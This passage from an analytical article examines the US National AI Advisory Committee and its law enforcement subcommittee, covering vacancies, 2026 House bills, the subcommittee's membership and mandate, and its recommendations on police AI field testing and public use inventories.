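However, an administration that does not want to use the committee can let terms run out, leave seats empty and call no meetings, all without dismissing anyone. The Act sets no deadline for filling vacancies, and section 5104 has no penalty for leaving the committee idle. The result would look much like the committee's condition in 2026, although the public record does not show whether anyone chose that outcome or the committee was simply a low priority.

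### Bills before Congress

Two House bills from 2026 would amend the Act, and neither appears to change the committee. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), on 27 April. It would change the definitions in section 5002 and add a section 5304, which would give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis. The bill's table of contents does not mention NAIAC. The bill would also have NIST set up a consortium to support the center, with members from universities, industry, federal laboratories and civil society, which are largely the groups the Act calls for on the advisory committee.

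H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would amend the same two places. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal year 2027 to 2032. It would leave section 5104 unchanged. The House Science Committee approved the bill that month as part of a package, which it announced in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

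This bill would also overlap with some of NAIAC's work. The Secretary of Commerce would send Congress a yearly report assessing international competition in AI, the first subject on the committee's list, and the center's director could send recommendations directly to OSTP and the National Security Council. The director would have to seek to consult companies, academics and nonprofits, but the bill does not require the director to consult NAIAC.

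## The required subcommittee on law enforcement

Section 5104(e) requires the committee's chairperson to establish a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement (NAIAC-LE), a duty that first appeared in the final text of the Act. The subcommittee must advise the President on bias, data security, adoptability and legal standards. The U.S. Code sets no size for the subcommittee, no qualifications for its members and no deadline for creating it. It also does not specify who appoints the members or whether they must belong to the full committee.

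### The four subjects

The subcommittee must advise on bias, including whether government use of facial recognition takes ethics into account and whether it needs more oversight, controls or limits. NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) describes another tool that raises similar problems, an AI system that selects vehicles for inspection at a checkpoint. Because the system selects vehicles rather than people, anyone testing it for racial bias must decide whether to record the race of the driver, the owner or all the passengers.

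Security of data includes police access to data as well as its protection. In its first publication, NAIAC's *Year 1 Report & Roadmap* (2024), the subcommittee asks whether police should be barred from using a tool if its developer collected personal data without consent. It also asks who else may see data that police gather to run an AI system, and whether officers may use it for other purposes.

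Adoptability means helping government and industry benefit from AI in policing while limiting abuse. This includes working out how much training officers need before a department starts using a tool. The National Policing Institute (2026) held a roundtable in April 2026. Of the agencies represented, 83 percent had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and 44 percent had given nobody any AI training. Agencies that attend such an event may be more interested in AI than most, so the figures may not hold for US police in general. The subcommittee also saw a danger in overly strict rules, because police might then rely more on interrogations and consent-based searches, which raise their own civil liberties concerns.

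Legal standards cover privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and disability rights. For example, the subcommittee considered a case in which police use AI to imitate the voice of a suspect's trusted friend and record the suspect saying something incriminating. Under the "misplaced trust" doctrine, people who confide in someone take the risk that the listener is working for the police. It asked whether that doctrine would make such a recording constitutional and admissible in court.

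Disability rights received little attention. None of the legal and ethical themes in the roadmap is about disability. The subcommittee's later list of groups to consider when testing for bias also leaves out disability, although the list was not meant to be complete.

### How the subcommittee got its members

NIST opened nominations for both the committee and the subcommittee on 8 September 2021, with a deadline of 25 October (*Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, Federal Register, 2021). Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, formally created the subcommittee at the first meeting in May 2022 (Edwards, *Commerce Department Announces Creation of National AI Advisory Committee*, 2022).

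The subcommittee then had no members for almost a year. According to NIST, its membership became final in April 2023, and it started work that August. Vogel had met the legal duty to "establish" a subcommittee, but it could not advise the President until 15 months after its creation.

Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, chaired the subcommittee. The committee's official page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists ten subcommittee members with terms from April 2023 to March 2026. Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief in Miami, was the only police officer. Anthony Bak worked for Palantir, a data analysis company, and Benji Hutchinson for Rank One Computing, which develops facial recognition. Esha Bhandari worked for the American Civil Liberties Union. Four members, including Bambauer, were university professors.

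Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO was the only person on both the subcommittee and the full committee. As a result, most of the people who wrote the advice about policing could not take part in the full committee's vote on it.

### Whether the subcommittee can advise the President directly

Under the Act, the subcommittee "shall provide advice to the President". Both of the committee's NIST charters add the words "through the Committee" and forbid subcommittees to send advice or work products directly to the President, the Initiative Office, the Secretary of Commerce or NIST. The full committee must first deliberate on and agree to any recommendation.

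The rules for subcommittees come partly from GSA's regulations under FACA (41 CFR part 102-3), which define a subcommittee as a group that reports to a parent committee and not directly to a federal officer or agency. FACA's requirements generally do not apply to such a group. But its meetings must follow FACA's openness rules if it makes recommendations directly to a federal officer or agency, or if the parent committee adopts its recommendations without further deliberation. The charters rule out direct advice, although the regulations allow for it.

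There is a good case for the charters' reading. Congress called the body a "subcommittee", put the provision inside the section on the committee, and gave the committee's chairperson the job of creating it. Section 5104(f) requires the full committee to include law enforcement in its reports to the President. Congress required a charter for the committee but did not mention one for the subcommittee. If the subcommittee advised the President independently, FACA might treat it as an advisory committee that needed its own charter. Advice that goes through the full committee can still count as advice to the President.

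On the other side, the charters add a condition that is not in the Act. The Act gives the committee and the subcommittee separate duties, and it has the committee advise the President and the Initiative Office but the subcommittee advise only the President. Congress would not have needed to name a recipient for the subcommittee's advice if it had wanted the subcommittee only to prepare drafts for the committee. A charter or regulation cannot override a statute. FACA also defines "advisory committee" to include subcommittees established by statute.

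FACA's rules on open meetings would not have been much of an obstacle either. NIST already announced the subcommittee's meetings publicly, as in the Federal Register's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee; Law Enforcement Subcommittee* (2024). In NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024), the designated federal officer confirms that the subcommittee operates under FACA.

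The charters' restriction matters most when the full committee does not act, because the subcommittee then has no other way to send a recommendation to the President. On 5 April 2024, all six subcommittee members present voted to recommend that the federal government invest in statewide collections of police body-camera footage, which independent researchers could analyze. The proposal was on the full committee's agenda on 2 May and 22 July, but it is missing from NIST's January 2025 list of the committee's publications, so the committee apparently never adopted it.

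The list also lacks a final version of NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a draft the subcommittee prepared for the full committee that July. Facial recognition is the only technology named in section 5104(e), yet the committee published no recommendation devoted to it.

Sending advice through the full committee is a reasonable default because it lets a wider group of experts correct mistakes. The complete ban on direct advice is harder to defend, since it lets the committee block advice that the Act requires the subcommittee to give. A future charter could let the committee attach comments to the subcommittee's advice but not block it.

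### The field testing recommendation

Field testing means trying out a tool in real police work before fully adopting it. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to federal agencies, required real-world testing of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Bambauer told FedScoop that federal police agencies had no standard way of doing such tests (*Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*), and the subcommittee set out to provide one.

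| Date in 2024 | Step | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Subcommittee approves a checklist and recommendations | Six in favor, none against, three absent |
| 2 May | Full committee first considers the document | None found |
| Summer, possibly 22 July | Full committee approves three recommendations | Approved; no tally found |
| 4 September | Full committee approves the findings, including the checklist | Unanimous |

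The committee's first recommendation was that OMB recommend a standard way for federal law enforcement agencies to test AI tools. Each test should be transparent, compare the tool with police work done without it, identify a testing method, and use measures that matter to the community. An agency could skip the test if another agency had already tested the tool under the same use policy and in similar conditions. The committee also wanted agencies to publish their plans and results, even for tools they decided not to adopt.

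The remaining recommendation asks for federal funding and research support as incentives for state and local police to run tests. In April, the subcommittee had set aside an option that would have required the tests without explicitly giving police any resources.

The checklist ranks testing methods by how well they can show that a tool caused a result. The best is a blind randomized trial, in which officers do not know whether a suggestion came from the AI tool or from another source. The weakest compares a case in which police used the tool with a similar case in which they did not.

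As an example of what a field study can measure, the committee cites research on the Miami police's Real Time Crime Center, which uses several technologies to help investigators. Violent crime cases that the center assisted had 66 percent higher odds of being cleared, or closed as solved, than similar cases without its help. The researchers controlled for the neighborhood and type of crime but did not assign cases at random, so the center may have taken cases that were easier to solve for other reasons.

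Bambauer reported that Miami's police department had found its own study "wasn't onerous", though she had expected the police to object that too much testing would slow their work. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the department had chosen to do the study and its assistant chief sat on the subcommittee. A small department with no research partner could find testing much harder.

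After the September vote, the document was ready to go to the President and the Initiative Office. There is no sign that OMB revised its memo in response. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, so the guidance the committee wanted to change no longer applied.

### Public inventories of police AI

Federal policy came closer to the subcommittee's advice on AI inventories, the public lists of AI uses that agencies have had to publish since 2020. In NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the 'Sensitive Law Enforcement'* (2024), the subcommittee complained that the Justice Department's 2022 disclosure was a single page. It listed one FBI use, a system for analyzing crime tips, and left out facial recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade.

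The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had nevertheless found that the department met all the inventory requirements. It explained that the department had deemed the missing programs "sensitive", which the department could do without outside review.

The subcommittee proposed limiting the exception for sensitive uses to information that would substantially undermine ongoing investigations or put officers or the public at risk. An agency's chief AI officer would have to approve each exclusion. A companion recommendation dealt with the exception for common commercial products, because agencies could use that exception to leave license plate readers out of their inventories. FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* reported that the subcommittee voted unanimously in February 2024 for edits to both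 proposals. A quorum of the full committee then approved the proposal on sensitive uses, but the document gives no vote count.

OMB's March memo expanded the inventories. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school that promotes transparency in policing, welcomed the change. Its *White House AI Policy* (2024) concluded that the guidance appeared to close a loophole the Justice Department had used to obscure the FBI's use of facial recognition. The memo also required agencies to publish figures on the uses they withheld, according to DataGuidance.

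The subcommittee probably does not deserve most of the credit. OMB had published a draft in November 2023, three months before the recommendation, and the Policing Project and others had commented on it. The FBI had also added Amazon's image analysis software, Rekognition, to its inventory shortly before the subcommittee voted.

OMB's (2024) response to public comments records that some critics thought the draft memo left too much room for secrecy. They warned that agencies could misuse it to shield AI used in law enforcement and immigration. The figures on withheld uses only partly address this concern, because they can show how many uses an agency is withholding but not what those uses are.

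Even a complete inventory might not show how often police use a tool. NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI*, published in May 2024, therefore calls for yearly reports on how law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI tools. Bambauer's example was facial recognition, which some people see as the start of a surveillance state and others as a tool that police seldom need. Miami's police told members they used it about 40 times a year, according to Biometric Update's *US AI advisory wants more disclosure on facial recognition use*.

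In an email during the April 2024 meeting, a member of the public argued that the recommended reporting rules should also cover intelligence agencies that work with police. The minutes record that the subcommittee reviewed a public comment after the meeting, but they include no reply.

### Membership and activity in 2025 and 2026

The subcommittee's last known publication is the September 2024 field testing document. Its members' terms ended in March 2026, and no reappointments or successors have been announced. As with the full committee, NIST still accepts nominations but does not publish a list of members, so it is unclear whether the subcommittee has any.

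The subcommittee probably became unable to send advice to the President while it still had members. The full committee, which must approve that advice, appears to have stopped meeting after January 2025, but the subcommittee could have had ten members in office for most of 2025 and early 2026. Letting the subcommittee advise the President directly would have solved only part of this problem, because it also cannot meet without NIST's approval.

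Reviving the subcommittee could require a new chairperson for the full committee, since the Act requires the chairperson to establish it. Vogel's term ended in April 2025, and no successor has been announced.
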